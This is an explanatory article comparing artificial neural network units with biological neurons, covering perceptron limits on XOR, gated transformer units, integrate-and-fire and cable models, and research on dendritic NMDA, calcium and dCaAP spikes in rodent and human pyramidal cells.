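# The computational complexity of single biological neurons and what it means for comparing brains with artificial neural networks

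## The artificial unit and the biological neuron

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells, combines them and sends out electrical pulses. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's AI systems, consist of huge numbers of a much simpler unit, a formula named after the cell and loosely modelled on it. The formula multiplies each input by a number, adds up the results and passes the total through one fixed function. In a living neuron, inputs interact on a branching tree before they reach the cell body, the response depends on when the inputs arrive, and the cell's chemistry changes with use. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025), a review of work that joins neuroscience and AI, describes the classic artificial unit as a dramatic oversimplification of the neuron. It is much less clear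 how large the gap is and whether its size matters.

Research on the computational complexity of single neurons tries to measure that gap. The answer matters outside neuroscience because people use it to estimate how much computing a whole brain does, and then to judge how close AI systems have come. Most of the strongest results concern detailed computer models of neurons rather than living cells because, as Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* explains, neuroscientists cannot record the full input-output behaviour of a real neuron. The results are also hard to interpret because "complex" has several meanings, and a neuron can be complex in one sense but not in another.

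### The artificial unit

The artificial unit, one node of an artificial neural network, computes

y = f(w·x + b)

An artificial unit computes y = f(w·x + b), where x is the list of inputs, w is a list with one weight per input, and w·x is the sum of each input times its weight. The bias b shifts that sum up or down, and the activation function f turns the result into the unit's output y. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) gives an example of a unit with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. Inputs of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 give a total of 0.87, which the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, turns into about 0.70. Another common choice for f, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training a network adjusts the weights and biases but doesn't change f.

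The formula derives from a paper on logic, *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943), which treated the firing of a neuron as a proposition that is either true or false. Their neuron fires when a fixed number of its excitatory synapses (contacts through which other cells push it towards firing) are active within a short window, but any active inhibitory synapse prevents it from firing. The required number does not depend on where the synapses are on the cell. McCulloch and Pitts placed every synapse on the cell body, so their model leaves out the branching tree. They could design a network of these neurons for any logical expression that met certain conditions. For example, they drew one that reproduces a known illusion in which a cold object held briefly to the skin feels hot.

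McCulloch and Pitts did not think that real neurons were as simple as the units in their model. They wrote that a neuron's readiness to fire shifts with electrical and chemical variables such as ion concentrations. They claimed that a suitably designed network of unchanging cells can be formally equivalent to a network whose cells do change, but added that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". A larger number of simple cells can therefore substitute for complexity inside each cell, and much of the later work on single neurons in effect measures how many simple units are needed to match one real neuron.

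Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, added learning and changed how inhibition worked. In McCulloch and Pitts's model, a single inhibitory input could stop a unit from firing, whereas Rosenblatt's unit fires when its excitatory impulses minus its inhibitory ones reach a threshold. Units that had been active gained "value", which made their later impulses count for more. Rosenblatt held that the system retained information in its connections rather than in stored pictures of what it had encountered. "Perceptron" now usually means a single threshold unit, but Rosenblatt used the name for the whole machine, which consisted of a retina of sensory points, one or two layers of association units with partly random wiring, and a set of response units.

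### What one threshold unit cannot compute

A threshold unit with two inputs gives 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than 0, and gives 0 otherwise. Suitable weights make it compute AND or OR. No weights make it compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of the two inputs is on. Jurafsky and Martin credit this result to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who published it in 1969, and the proof is short. Suppose that some choice of weights and bias did the job. Each of the four possible inputs then imposes a condition:

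- Input 0,0 must give 0, so b ≤ 0.
- Input 1,0 must give 1, so w₁ + b > 0.
- Input 0,1 must give 1, so w₂ + b > 0.
- Input 1,1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0.

Adding the conditions for 1,0 and 0,1 gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is zero or negative, w₁ + w₂ + b is at least as large as w₁ + w₂ + 2b, so it is also positive, which contradicts the condition for 1,1.

A threshold unit with two inputs draws one straight line through the plane of those inputs and outputs 1 only on one side of it. No straight line separates (0,1) and (1,0) from (0,0) and (1,1), so the unit cannot compute XOR. Researchers call a task linearly separable when one weighted sum and one threshold can solve it. XOR is not linearly separable, and neither is parity, the task of determining whether an odd number of inputs are on, because holding all but two inputs at zero turns parity into XOR.

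Three units in two layers are enough to get past the limit. The solution that Jurafsky and Martin present uses ReLU units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂)

| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The units in the middle give the same pair of values for 0,1 as for 1,0, so a single weighted sum of those values is enough to compute the output.

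*Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a chapter in a set of online course notes, explains that the two men proved only that single-layer perceptrons cannot compute XOR, but many people came to believe that neural networks in general could not. A network can compute functions that its individual units cannot. For the same reason, making each unit more powerful does not necessarily make the network more powerful, because a network of simpler units may already be able to compute the same functions.

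### Units in today's networks

The weighted sum survives in the transformer, the network design behind current large language models, but it has company. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, took the layers of a transformer that consist of ordinary units and replaced the first step with a gated one. A gated unit forms two weighted sums of the same inputs, passes one of them through an activation function and multiplies the two results:

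h = f(w·x) × (v·x)

When f is the Swish function (a number times its own sigmoid), the design is called SwiGLU. The second set of weights makes the layer larger, so Shazeer cut the number of hidden units by a third to keep the comparison with the older layer fair. SwiGLU has since become standard in open models, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among those that use it.

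Multiplication lets a single element compute XOR. If both weighted sums are x₁ − x₂ and f is left out, the output is (x₁ − x₂)², which is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. With Swish as f, the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) give 0, 0.27, 0.73 and 0, and a threshold at 0.1 converts these to XOR. The claim that a biological neuron can solve XOR while an artificial unit cannot is therefore true of the plain threshold unit but false of the gated one, unless the gated one is counted as several units.

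Attention, the mechanism that moves information between pieces of a text inside a transformer, also multiplies signals. The network computes a weight for each piece from the current signals, scales the weights to add up to one, and uses them to form a weighted sum. These weights change with every input, whereas the w of a plain unit is fixed after training. *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020) treats the scaling as the critical difference between attention and gating, because attention often has a single focus, while gates can open or close everywhere at once. Some newer models use less attention but still include it. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) compared eleven high-performing open-weight models as of September 2026, and every one kept an explicit path for retrieving information from individual pieces of text.

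The term "gating" is used loosely. Sigaud, Masson and colleagues (2015), in *Gated networks*, define a gated network as one that multiplies the outputs of at least two neurons. *Mamba* (2023) objects that popular usage of this kind counts almost anything with a multiplication as gating, including standard attention. For comparisons with biology, the label matters less than the fact that artificial networks now commonly multiply signals together.

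### The biological neuron

Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, in *Neuronal Dynamics*, divide a typical neuron into three parts. The dendrites are branches that collect signals from other neurons. The cell body, or soma, combines the signals that reach it. The axon is a long fibre that carries the output to other cells, sometimes over several centimetres. A neuron in the vertebrate cortex often connects to more than 10,000 others. Much of the research on single-neuron complexity concerns pyramidal cells, which have roughly triangular cell bodies and are the main excitatory neurons of the cerebral cortex.

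A neuron's output consists of spikes, also called action potentials, which are voltage pulses about 100 millivolts high that last one to two milliseconds. A given neuron's spikes all look alike, so they carry information in their number and timing, not their shape. The neuron cannot fire again immediately after a spike, however strong the input.

A synapse is where the axon of one neuron meets a dendrite or the cell body of another. At the most common kind, the chemical synapse, a tiny gap separates the two cells. A spike that arrives at the end of the axon triggers reactions that release transmitter molecules into the gap. Receptors on the far side detect the transmitter, channels open in the membrane, and ions flow into the receiving cell and change its voltage. At rest, the inside of a neuron is at about −65 millivolts relative to its surroundings. An excitatory synapse raises the voltage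 towards the firing threshold, and an inhibitory synapse lowers it.

One excitatory input raises a neuron's voltage by roughly 1 millivolt, and the threshold for firing is 20 to 30 millivolts above rest, so a handful of inputs is not enough to make the neuron fire. Gerstner and colleagues estimate that it takes about 20 to 50 incoming spikes within a short time.

These figures also explain where the artificial unit came from. When only a few inputs arrive, their voltage changes roughly add up, so the size of each change acts like a weight and the firing threshold acts like f. The formula leaves out time and the shape of the cell.

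### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

The simplest model with time in it is older than the artificial unit. Börgers, in *Linear Integrate-and-Fire (LIF) Neurons*, traces it to the work of Louis Édouard Lapicque in 1907. The model treats the cell membrane as a small electrical circuit. The membrane is a good insulator, so it stores charge like a capacitor, but it is not a perfect one, and some of the charge leaks away through what amounts to a resistor. *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, a section of the online edition of *Neuronal Dynamics*, starts from the rule that incoming current must either charge the capacitor or pass through the resistor, and arrives at

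τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R·I(t)

In this equation, u is the cell's voltage, u_rest its resting value, I(t) the input current at time t, and R the membrane's resistance. The term −(u − u_rest) pulls the voltage back towards rest, and R·I(t) pushes it away. The time constant τ, the product of resistance and capacitance, determines how quickly the voltage changes and is around 10 milliseconds for a typical neuron. When u reaches the threshold, the neuron fires, u drops to a lower reset value, and the equation applies again.

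Because of the leak, the timing of inputs affects whether the neuron fires. If the threshold is 20 millivolts above rest and each input raises the voltage by 1 millivolt, twenty-five simultaneous inputs raise it by 25 millivolts, and the neuron fires. If the same inputs arrive 4 milliseconds apart, the voltage never gets more than about 3 millivolts above rest, because most of each contribution leaks away before many others arrive. The formula y = f(w·x + b) cannot represent this difference unless its inputs include timing.

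The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is still a point neuron, a model without spatial extent. It combines all inputs into a single current, I(t), regardless of which branch received them. When inputs arrive together, the voltage jumps by their weighted sum, and the neuron fires if that sum is large enough, so the XOR proof applies unchanged. In a real cell, an input's location matters because stretches of dendrite process their inputs locally before the cell body sums the results.

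### Four meanings of "more complex"

Few people would deny that a biological neuron is more complex than an artificial unit, but it is hard to say how much more, because "complex" can refer to at least four different quantities.

The amount of calculation a computer needs to simulate a neuron depends heavily on how faithful the simulation must be. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes a few arithmetic operations per time step. A compartmental model, which divides the neuron into many short segments with a voltage equation for each, takes far more. A related measure is the size of a surrogate network, an artificial network trained to imitate a neuron model, but it is easy to read too much into this number. Quanta Magazine reports one such network of about 1,000 units, with the warning that this does not make the neuron exactly 1,000 times as complex as a single unit.

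A neuron's functional range is the set of input-output functions it can compute as its adjustable parameters vary. Simulation cost, by contrast, concerns the neuron at a single setting of those parameters. The functional range of a threshold unit with two binary inputs includes fourteen of the sixteen possible functions of those inputs, all except XOR and its negation.

The amount of computation needed to simulate a system does not determine the range of functions the system can be adjusted to compute. Simulating the water running through a kitchen tap in full detail requires solving the equations of fluid motion on a very fine grid, and a second of flow can keep a large computer busy for a long time. But if the input is the position of the handle and the output is whether water reaches the sink, the tap computes only whether the handle has been turned past a threshold. Tightening the washer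 changes the threshold, and nothing else about the tap is adjustable. A single threshold unit could replace it if the details of the flow didn't matter. By contrast, a lookup table with twenty binary inputs and about a million adjustable entries can compute any yes-or-no function of those inputs with one memory read. The branches and ion channels of a neuron certainly take a lot of computation to simulate, but that alone doesn't show whether they widen the range of functions the neuron can compute, as the table's entries do, or only add physical detail, like the eddies in the water.

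Storage is the amount of information a neuron can hold. Its parameters hold lasting information, but its functional range limits how much of this can show in behaviour. A device that can compute only fourteen distinguishable functions reveals at most log₂ 14 bits (about 3.8) through its behaviour, however precise its weights are. A neuron can also hold information briefly in its voltage. In a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the voltage holds a trace of recent input that fades within a few tens of milliseconds.

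A neuron might be capable of a computation that it never performs in a living animal, because the right pattern of inputs never arrives or because no learning process sets its synapses as that computation requires. Measurements on an isolated cell, or on a model of one, therefore cannot show how much of its neurons' computational capacity a brain uses. Timothy Lillicrap of DeepMind and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador suggested to Quanta Magazine that researchers will have to study neurons within their circuits, as well as individually, to learn how the brain uses the complexity of its neurons.

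## How dendrites combine their inputs

An input's effect on a real neuron depends on where it lands on the dendritic tree and which other inputs are active nearby. A pyramidal cell has several basal dendrites, which spread from the cell body, and one thick apical dendrite, which rises towards the surface of the cortex. The apical dendrite has thinner side branches, called oblique dendrites, and ends in a tuft of fine branches near the surface.

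Most dendrites are active, meaning they contain channels that open or close in response to the local voltage. But even a passive branch, in which voltage only spreads and leaks away, lets a neuron compute functions that a threshold unit cannot.

### Passive branches

In the 1950s and 1960s, the neuroscientist Wilfrid Rall worked out how voltage spreads through a passive dendrite by treating the branch as a leaky electrical cable. His cable equation is

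τ ∂V/∂t = λ² ∂²V/∂x² − V

V is the voltage above rest at distance x along the branch and time t, and τ is the same membrane time constant as in the integrate-and-fire neuron. The term −V is the leak. The new term, λ² ∂²V/∂x², depends on how the voltage at each point differs from the voltage on either side of it, and describes the current that flows inside the branch from higher to lower voltage. If the whole branch has the same voltage, this term is zero and the equation reduces to the integrate-and-fire equation without input current.

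The length constant λ determines how far voltage spreads:

λ = √((d/4) × (R_m/R_i))

Here d is the branch's diameter, R_m is the resistance of its membrane, and R_i is the resistance of the fluid inside it. Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025), in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, use 15,000 Ω·cm² for R_m and 150 Ω·cm for R_i, which gives a branch one micrometre thick a length constant of 500 micrometres. In a long unbranched cable, a steady voltage falls to 37% of its starting value after one length constant and to 14% after two.

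A real tree can lose voltage faster, because other branches and the cell body draw off current. In slices of human cortex, Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020) measured a length constant of 195 micrometres from dendrite to cell body, reported in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*. (Layer 2/3 is the upper part of the six-layered cortex, where human pyramidal cells are especially large.) At that rate, about 13% of a steady voltage remains after 400 micrometres. Brief signals fade even more. In the computer models in *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* (Eyal, Verhoog and colleagues, 2018), a single synapse raises the voltage by about 10 millivolts where it joins the dendrite, but by only 0.3 millivolts at the cell body.

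Signals from distant synapses also arrive late and spread out in time. Rall showed that after a brief input, the voltage anywhere in the tree is a sum of exponential decays:

V(t) = c₀e^(−t/τ₀) + c₁e^(−t/τ₁) + c₂e^(−t/τ₂) + …

The slowest decay has time constant τ₀, the membrane time constant. The faster decays describe how voltage evens out between different parts of the tree. The time constants are the same throughout a tree, but the coefficients c₀, c₁ and so on depend on the input's location, so near and far inputs produce differently shaped responses at the cell body. Shapira and colleagues report that synaptic signals travel along the apical dendrites of layer 2/3 cells at about 0.9 metres per second in humans and 0.7 in rats. At that speed, a signal takes a little over half a millisecond to travel half a millimetre along a human dendrite.

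Attenuation and delay alone would not take a neuron far beyond a weighted sum, since a distant synapse would simply have a smaller weight and a later effect. The more interesting departure comes from how synapses work. A synapse opens channels rather than adding a fixed amount of voltage, and the current through those channels is

I = g(E − V)

where g is the conductance of the open channels, V is now the actual membrane voltage and E is the voltage at which the current stops, about 0 millivolts for an excitatory synapse. The difference E − V is the driving force. At rest, with V at −65 millivolts, it is 65 millivolts. If a neighbouring input has already raised the local voltage to −35 millivolts, only 35 are left, and the same synapse passes little more than half as much current. Two inputs on one branch therefore add up to less than their sum. Inputs on separate branches barely affect each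 other's driving force, so their contributions add up almost in full at the cell body.

### A function that passive branches can compute

Cazé, Humphries and Gutkin (2013) showed in *Passive Dendrites Enable Single Neurons to Compute Linearly Non-separable Functions* that this loss is enough to let a neuron compute functions that a single threshold unit cannot. A simplified example shows why. Let g be the input's conductance as a multiple of the branch's leak conductance, and V the voltage as a fraction of the distance from rest to the reversal potential E. A steady input raises the voltage until the incoming current equals the leak current, which happens when g(1 − V) = V, or V = g/(1 + g). One input with g = 1 gives 0.5, and two such inputs on the same branch give 0.67 instead of 1.

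Inputs x₁ and x₂ are now on one branch, and x₃ and x₄ are on another. We assume that the branches do not influence each other, that the cell body adds their voltages, and that the neuron fires when the total exceeds 0.8.

| Active inputs | Total at the cell body | Fires? |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.5 | No |
| Two on the same branch | 0.67 | No |
| One on each branch | 1.0 | Yes |
| Two on one branch, one on the other | 1.17 | Yes |
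| All four | 1.33 | Yes |

The neuron fires exactly when each branch has at least one active input, so it computes (x₁ or x₂) and (x₃ or x₄).

No threshold unit can do this. Suppose that a unit with weights w₁ to w₄ and threshold θ could. It must fire for x₁ with x₃ and for x₂ with x₄, so w₁ + w₃ > θ and w₂ + w₄ > θ. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ > 2θ. It must not fire for x₁ with x₂ or for x₃ with x₄, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ and w₃ + w₄ ≤ θ. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ ≤ 2θ, which contradicts the first sum, so the function is not linearly separable.

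Cazé and colleagues also counted how many more functions a neuron can compute when it has one such branch in addition to ordinary linear summation. They allowed only excitatory inputs and did not count functions separately if they differed only in how the inputs were labelled. The branch added no functions with three inputs or fewer. A saturating branch (one whose response levels off, as in the example) added three functions with four inputs and thousands with six. The researchers also proved that a neuron with enough saturating branches can compute every function in which switching on an input never switches off the output. Any such function can be written as a list of "or" conditions that must all hold, so the neuron can use one branch per condition and a threshold that is reached only when all the branches respond.

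XOR is not a function of this kind, because its output switches off when the second input comes on. Excitatory inputs cannot cause that as long as no branch responds less to more input. Showing that a neuron can compute a linearly non-separable function therefore does not show that it can compute XOR, although people often use XOR to stand for both abilities.

The evidence that real cells use passive branches this way is indirect. Experiments on stellate cells, small inhibitory neurons of the cerebellum, had shown that inputs far out on their dendrites always produce a combined response smaller than the sum of their separate responses. Cazé and colleagues then built a model of such a cell and gave it four groups of 100 input neurons, with two groups on each of two dendrites. The model was more likely to fire when the two active groups were on different dendrites than when they shared one.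 Because the groups' placement changed only the probability of firing, the model only approximates the logical function. Cazé (2022) later generalized the claim in *All neurons can perform linearly non-separable computations*.

### The NMDA spike

Many dendrites of pyramidal cells can do the opposite and respond to two neighbouring inputs with more than their sum. Much of this depends on a receptor for glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter in the cortex. Most excitatory synapses there contain AMPA receptors, which open when glutamate binds to them, and NMDA receptors, which also need a raised voltage. At rest, a magnesium ion plugs the channel of the NMDA receptor. Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, use a standard formula for the fraction of the conductance that is free of this block at voltage V, in millivolts:

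fraction = 1 / (1 + ([Mg²⁺]/3.57) × e^(−0.077V))

With a magnesium concentration of 1 millimole per litre, the unblocked fraction of the NMDA receptor's conductance is 2% at −65 millivolts, 14% at −40 and 43% at −20. The driving force shrinks over this range, but the conductance rises faster, so the receptor passes almost four times as much current at −40 millivolts as at −65.

This makes a runaway response possible. When several synapses on a stretch of dendrite are active together, the AMPA receptors raise the local voltage, which frees some NMDA receptors from their block. Current through these receptors raises the voltage further, which frees more of them. Below a certain number of active synapses, the leak current outweighs the synaptic current and the voltage falls back. Above that number, the voltage jumps to a plateau, called an NMDA spike. *Synaptic integration and NMDA spikes in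 a layer 5 pyramidal neuron model* (Farinella, Gleeson and colleagues, 2011) gives its local size as 40 to 50 millivolts and its duration as 50 to 100 milliseconds, far longer than an ordinary spike. Only receptors that have bound glutamate can open, so the NMDA spike stays close to the active synapses.

*NMDA spikes mediate amplification of inputs in the rat piriform cortex* reports this jump in living tissue. The experimenters stimulated fibres that carry smell signals and gradually increased the stimulus. The response at the cell body grew in proportion until it reached about 14 millivolts, and then a spike of about 27 millivolts appeared. APV, a drug that blocks NMDA receptors, removed the jump. For stimuli just above the threshold, it cut the area under the voltage curve by 88%.

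Alon Polsky, Bartlett Mel and Jackie Schiller tested what this means for the tree as a whole in *Computational subunits in thin dendrites of pyramidal cells* (2004). They stimulated two sites on the thin dendrites of pyramidal cells in slices of rat cortex, alone and together. Inputs close together on one branch combined along an S-shaped curve, with a steep rise where their joint effect triggered a local spike. Inputs on different branches simply added up. These results support a picture of the neuron in which each branch is a dendritic subunit with a threshold of its own:

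y = f(g(w₁·x₁) + g(w₂·x₂) + …)

Here, xⱼ is the list of inputs to branch j, wⱼ is the list of their weights, g is the S-shaped response of a branch, and f is the firing threshold at the cell body. The formula has the same form as a small two-layer artificial neural network.

A neuron with two spiking branches can compute (x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄), with one pair of inputs on each branch. When two inputs are active, it fires if they share a branch and stays silent if they don't, which reverses the passive neuron's preference. This function isn't linearly separable either, as can be shown by reversing the inequalities in the earlier proof. Saturating branches could in principle compute it too, but may need many more of them. For ten pairs of inputs, a neuron needs ten spiking branches, one per pair. With one saturating branch per "or" condition, it needs 1,024, one for each way of choosing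 an input from every pair. Cazé and colleagues note more generally that the number of saturating branches may grow exponentially where the number of spiking ones grows only linearly. The NMDA receptor also greatly increases the size of the artificial network needed to imitate a pyramidal cell model.

However, the same branch can respond with more or less than the sum of its inputs, depending on their timing. Li and colleagues simulated human dendrites with both AMPA and NMDA receptors. When all the synapses were active at once, the responses mostly fell below the sum, because the AMPA receptors closed quickly and the driving force dropped. When the same kinds of synapses were active at scattered times over a longer period, the NMDA receptors had time to take effect and the responses rose above the sum.

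### The order of inputs and the calcium spike

Dendrites can also respond to the order in which their inputs arrive. Tiago Branco, Beverley Clark and Michael Häusser showed this in *Dendritic discrimination of temporal input sequences in cortical neurons* (2010) by activating a row of synapses along one dendrite in a brain slice. They used glutamate uncaging, in which laser light releases glutamate from an inactive compound at chosen spots. Activating the synapses in order from the tip of the branch towards the cell body produced a larger voltage at the cell body, and more spikes, than the reverse order.

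Rall's cable theory and the properties of NMDA receptors together explain why the order matters. Little current can escape from the thin, closed end of a branch, so an input there causes a large local change in voltage. If the sequence starts at that end, the raised voltage spreads towards the later synapses and helps to relieve the magnesium block on their NMDA receptors. A sequence that starts near the cell body loses much of its early current into the rest of the cell. In a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with equal weights, swapping the order of the synapses while keeping the arrival times the same would not change the response.

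NMDA spikes are local, and a signal from the tuft of a layer 5 pyramidal cell has to cross most of the thickness of the cortex to reach the cell body. These cells have a second mechanism that carries signals over that distance. Matthew Larkum, Julius Zhu and Bert Sakmann described it in *A new cellular mechanism for coupling inputs arriving at different cortical layers* (1999), from recordings in slices of rat cortex. When a layer 5 cell fires, the spike travels down the axon and also back up the apical dendrite. Neither this returning spike nor a moderate input to the tuft has much effect on its own. If the two occur within several milliseconds of each other, they open calcium channels in the upper part of the apical dendrite and set off a broad calcium spike, which makes the cell fire a burst of spikes instead of a single one. Inhibition of the upper dendrite can prevent the burst.

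A layer 5 cell can therefore signal that an input near its cell body and one at its tuft arrived together, even though the tuft input alone would have almost no effect at the cell body. This finding comes from rats and may only partly apply to humans. Gidon and colleagues cite work showing that layer 5 dendrites are less excitable in humans than in rodents.

### A dendritic spike that weakens with stronger input

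NMDA spikes and the calcium spikes of layer 5 both favour strong, combined input, but Gidon and colleagues found a dendritic spike in human layer 2/3 cells that does the opposite. They recorded from slices of cortex surgically removed from patients with epilepsy or brain tumours, with one electrode at the cell body and another on the apical dendrite. When they injected current into the dendrite far enough from the cell body, it often fired spikes of its own. Blocking sodium channels with tetrodotoxin left these spikes intact, while blocking calcium channels with cadmium abolished them. The researchers named them dendritic calcium action potentials, or dCaAPs.

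The spikes were about 44 millivolts high and 4 milliseconds wide on average. Of 39 cells, 27 fired a series of them during a sustained current and 12 fired only one. Unlike an ordinary spike, a dCaAP was largest when the current just reached the threshold and shrank as the current increased. Across 12 dendrites, the decline roughly followed an exponential curve with a constant of 0.39 times the threshold current. On that curve, a current of twice the threshold produces a spike about 8% of the maximum height.

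The effect on the cell's output varied more between cells. In 17 of 37 cells, a dCaAP could trigger a spike at the cell body, immediately or after a delay, but in the other 20 it stayed in the dendrite. Among 12 cells in which a series of dCaAPs reached the cell body, 4 fired less as the dendritic current increased. One of these fired at 260 and 275 picoamperes but not at lower or higher currents. Injecting more current at the cell body produced more spikes, as usual.

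XOR requires a response that rises and then falls as input increases. If one input brings the dendrite just past the threshold and two inputs push it well past, the dendrite responds to either input alone but hardly at all to both. Gidon and colleagues demonstrated this only in a compartmental model. They gave a digitally reconstructed neuron two input pathways of 25 excitatory synapses each, on the same part of the apical dendrite. Each pathway alone triggered a full dCaAP, and both together produced a much smaller one. Adding 20 inhibitory synapses to the two active pathways restored the large spike, because inhibition brought the voltage back to the level at which the spike is strongest.

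The recordings show that the spike weakens as the current increases, but they do not show a dendrite computing XOR. The electrodes delivered current at a single point, and the two pathways and their synapses existed only in the simulation. The researchers also wrote the weakening into the model's equations to match their recordings, so the simulation shows what would happen if synapses drove a real dendrite the way the injected current did. Other groups have trained neuron models to solve XOR, but also only in simulation.

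Yoon (2024), in *Geometrical determinant of nonlinear synaptic integration in human cortical pyramidal neurons*, later looked for the effect by activating synaptic receptors. Glutamate uncaging at up to 35 synapses on the tuft dendrites of human layer 2/3 cells produced no XOR-like response at the cell body. This does not refute the effect, because Yoon recorded only from the cell body, and more than half of the dCaAPs that Gidon and colleagues recorded did not reach it. Yoon's laser also moved from one synapse to the next in 0.12 milliseconds, so all 35 were active within about 4 milliseconds.

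Li and colleagues simulated human neurons using Gidon and colleagues' equations for dendritic calcium action potentials (dCaAPs). The simulated cells gave an XOR-like response, firing to either input pathway alone but not to both together, when synapses were active at random, scattered times. The response disappeared when all the synapses were active at once. Scattered input to both pathways held the dendrite at a high voltage, so new dCaAPs started from well above the threshold, where the equations make them weak. At 10 millivolts above the threshold, the current behind the spike falls to 43% of its value at the threshold. The cell body was also stuck at a high voltage and stopped firing. The effect was robust within the model, appearing in at least 18 of 20 runs with different random inputs under each tested condition and in three human cell shapes. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, it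 has not yet been tested in living cells.

It is also unclear how unusual human neurons are in this respect. Larkum, whose laboratory made the recordings, said in remarks published by the Berlin neuroscience centre ECN that almost nothing was known about these dendrites in species other than humans and rodents, or about how they behave when the whole brain is active.

### Dendrites in living animals

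The 2024 review *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite* describes the spike at the start of the axon as "just the final step in a cascade of non-linear operations". Experimenters choose the pattern of input in a brain slice, so only recordings from living animals can show whether ordinary brain activity triggers this cascade.

Some of the best evidence that dendritic spikes contribute to what a cell responds to comes from Spencer Smith, Ikuko Smith, Branco and Häusser's *Dendritic spikes enhance stimulus selectivity in cortical neurons in vivo* (2013). They recorded directly from the dendrites of pyramidal cells in the visual cortex of living mice and found bursts of spikes that began in the dendrites and depended on the orientation of what the mouse saw. Lowering the cell's voltage or blocking its NMDA receptors from the inside could suppress these bursts, and both treatments also made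 the voltage at the cell body less selective for orientation. This evidence is not conclusive, because neither treatment affects dendritic spikes alone. Blocking NMDA receptors, for example, also removes the current they carry when no spike occurs.

Experiments in living rodents have also linked active dendrites to learning, the combination of sensory and motor signals, and the formation of place fields, which are the locations where a given cell of the hippocampus fires (listed in Testa-Silva, Rosier and colleagues, 2022, *High synaptic threshold for dendritic NMDA spike generation in human layer 2/3*).

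Dendrites in living animals can also be active while the cell body is not. Gidon and colleagues cite recordings from rodents in which dendrites fired at more than 200 spikes per second, independently of the cell body. Cazé and colleagues point to cells in the visual cortex that stay silent even when the calcium signal in one of their dendrites is at its maximum. They suggest that such a cell may fire only when several branches respond together, as in the example with saturating branches. Attila Losonczy's group at Columbia University imaged pyramidal cells in the hippocampus of behaving mice and also found dendritic activity that differed from the cell body's.

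These observations are hard to explain with a point-neuron model, which has only one voltage. They provide less evidence about how much the extra activity adds to the neuron's output. A dendritic spike that never reaches the cell body sends no signal to other neurons at that moment, but it may change nearby synapses and so affect how the cell responds later.

### How easily human dendrites produce NMDA spikes

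No comparable recordings exist from the dendrites of living people, so the evidence on human neurons comes from tissue removed in surgery and from models based on that tissue. Human dendrites are longer and thicker than those of rodents, and researchers disagree about how this affects NMDA spikes.

Eyal and colleagues reconstructed six human layer 2/3 cells and built models of them, fitted to recordings from surgical tissue and to measurements of synapses from autopsies. In the models, about 20 active synapses on one branch were enough to set off an NMDA spike. The models suggested that human cells, because they have many long basal branches, could produce about 25 such spikes independently at the same time, compared with about 14 in the corresponding rat cell. Setting off all 25 would take about 500 of the cell's roughly 30,000 synapses, provided that the active ones lay on the right branches.

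Testa-Silva and colleagues then looked for NMDA spikes in real human cells and found fewer than expected. They released glutamate from a fine pipette next to the dendrites of nine cells, and only three produced a clear NMDA spike. In separate experiments, they stimulated nearby nerve fibres, and two of eight human cells produced the spike, compared with eleven of fifteen mouse cells. The balance between the two receptor types did not differ significantly between the species. In the researchers' models, the difference in spiking came mainly from the thickness of the dendrites. The modelled basal branches averaged 1.34 micrometres across in the human cell and 0.72 in the mouse cell.

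According to cable theory, a small current in a long passive branch produces a voltage change proportional to d^(−3/2), where d is the branch's diameter. With everything else equal, a branch a little over half as thick therefore responds about 2.5 times as strongly. A thicker branch needs more active synapses to reach the voltage at which the current through its NMDA receptors becomes self-reinforcing.

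Yoon disputed the idea that only some human cells can do this. In a much larger sample of 172 cells from 22 patients, Yoon used glutamate uncaging to activate 20 to 35 synapses along a short stretch of a single branch. Once enough synapses were active, basal, oblique and tuft dendrites all responded with more than the sum of their inputs, and calcium began to enter the branch at the same threshold. Yoon expressed this threshold as the voltage the inputs would have produced at the cell body if they had simply added together. It fell steadily with distance from the trunk of the apical dendrite. Yoon found a similar rule in rat cells. On this account, inputs close to the trunk may seem to add linearly only because the whole cell fires before they reach the local threshold.

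The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. Testa-Silva and colleagues asked how often a given kind of stimulation produces a clear spike, while Yoon asked whether a branch can produce a more-than-additive response when enough neighbouring synapses are active. A human dendrite may well produce NMDA spikes and still need more input than a mouse dendrite to do so. Yoon's threshold doesn't settle whether it does, because it is a voltage at the cell body rather than a number of synapses. A higher threshold would also be consistent with Eyal and colleagues' count of 25 independent spikes, since a cell can have more branches that are each harder to trigger, but it would make it less likely that many branches are active at once in ordinary use.

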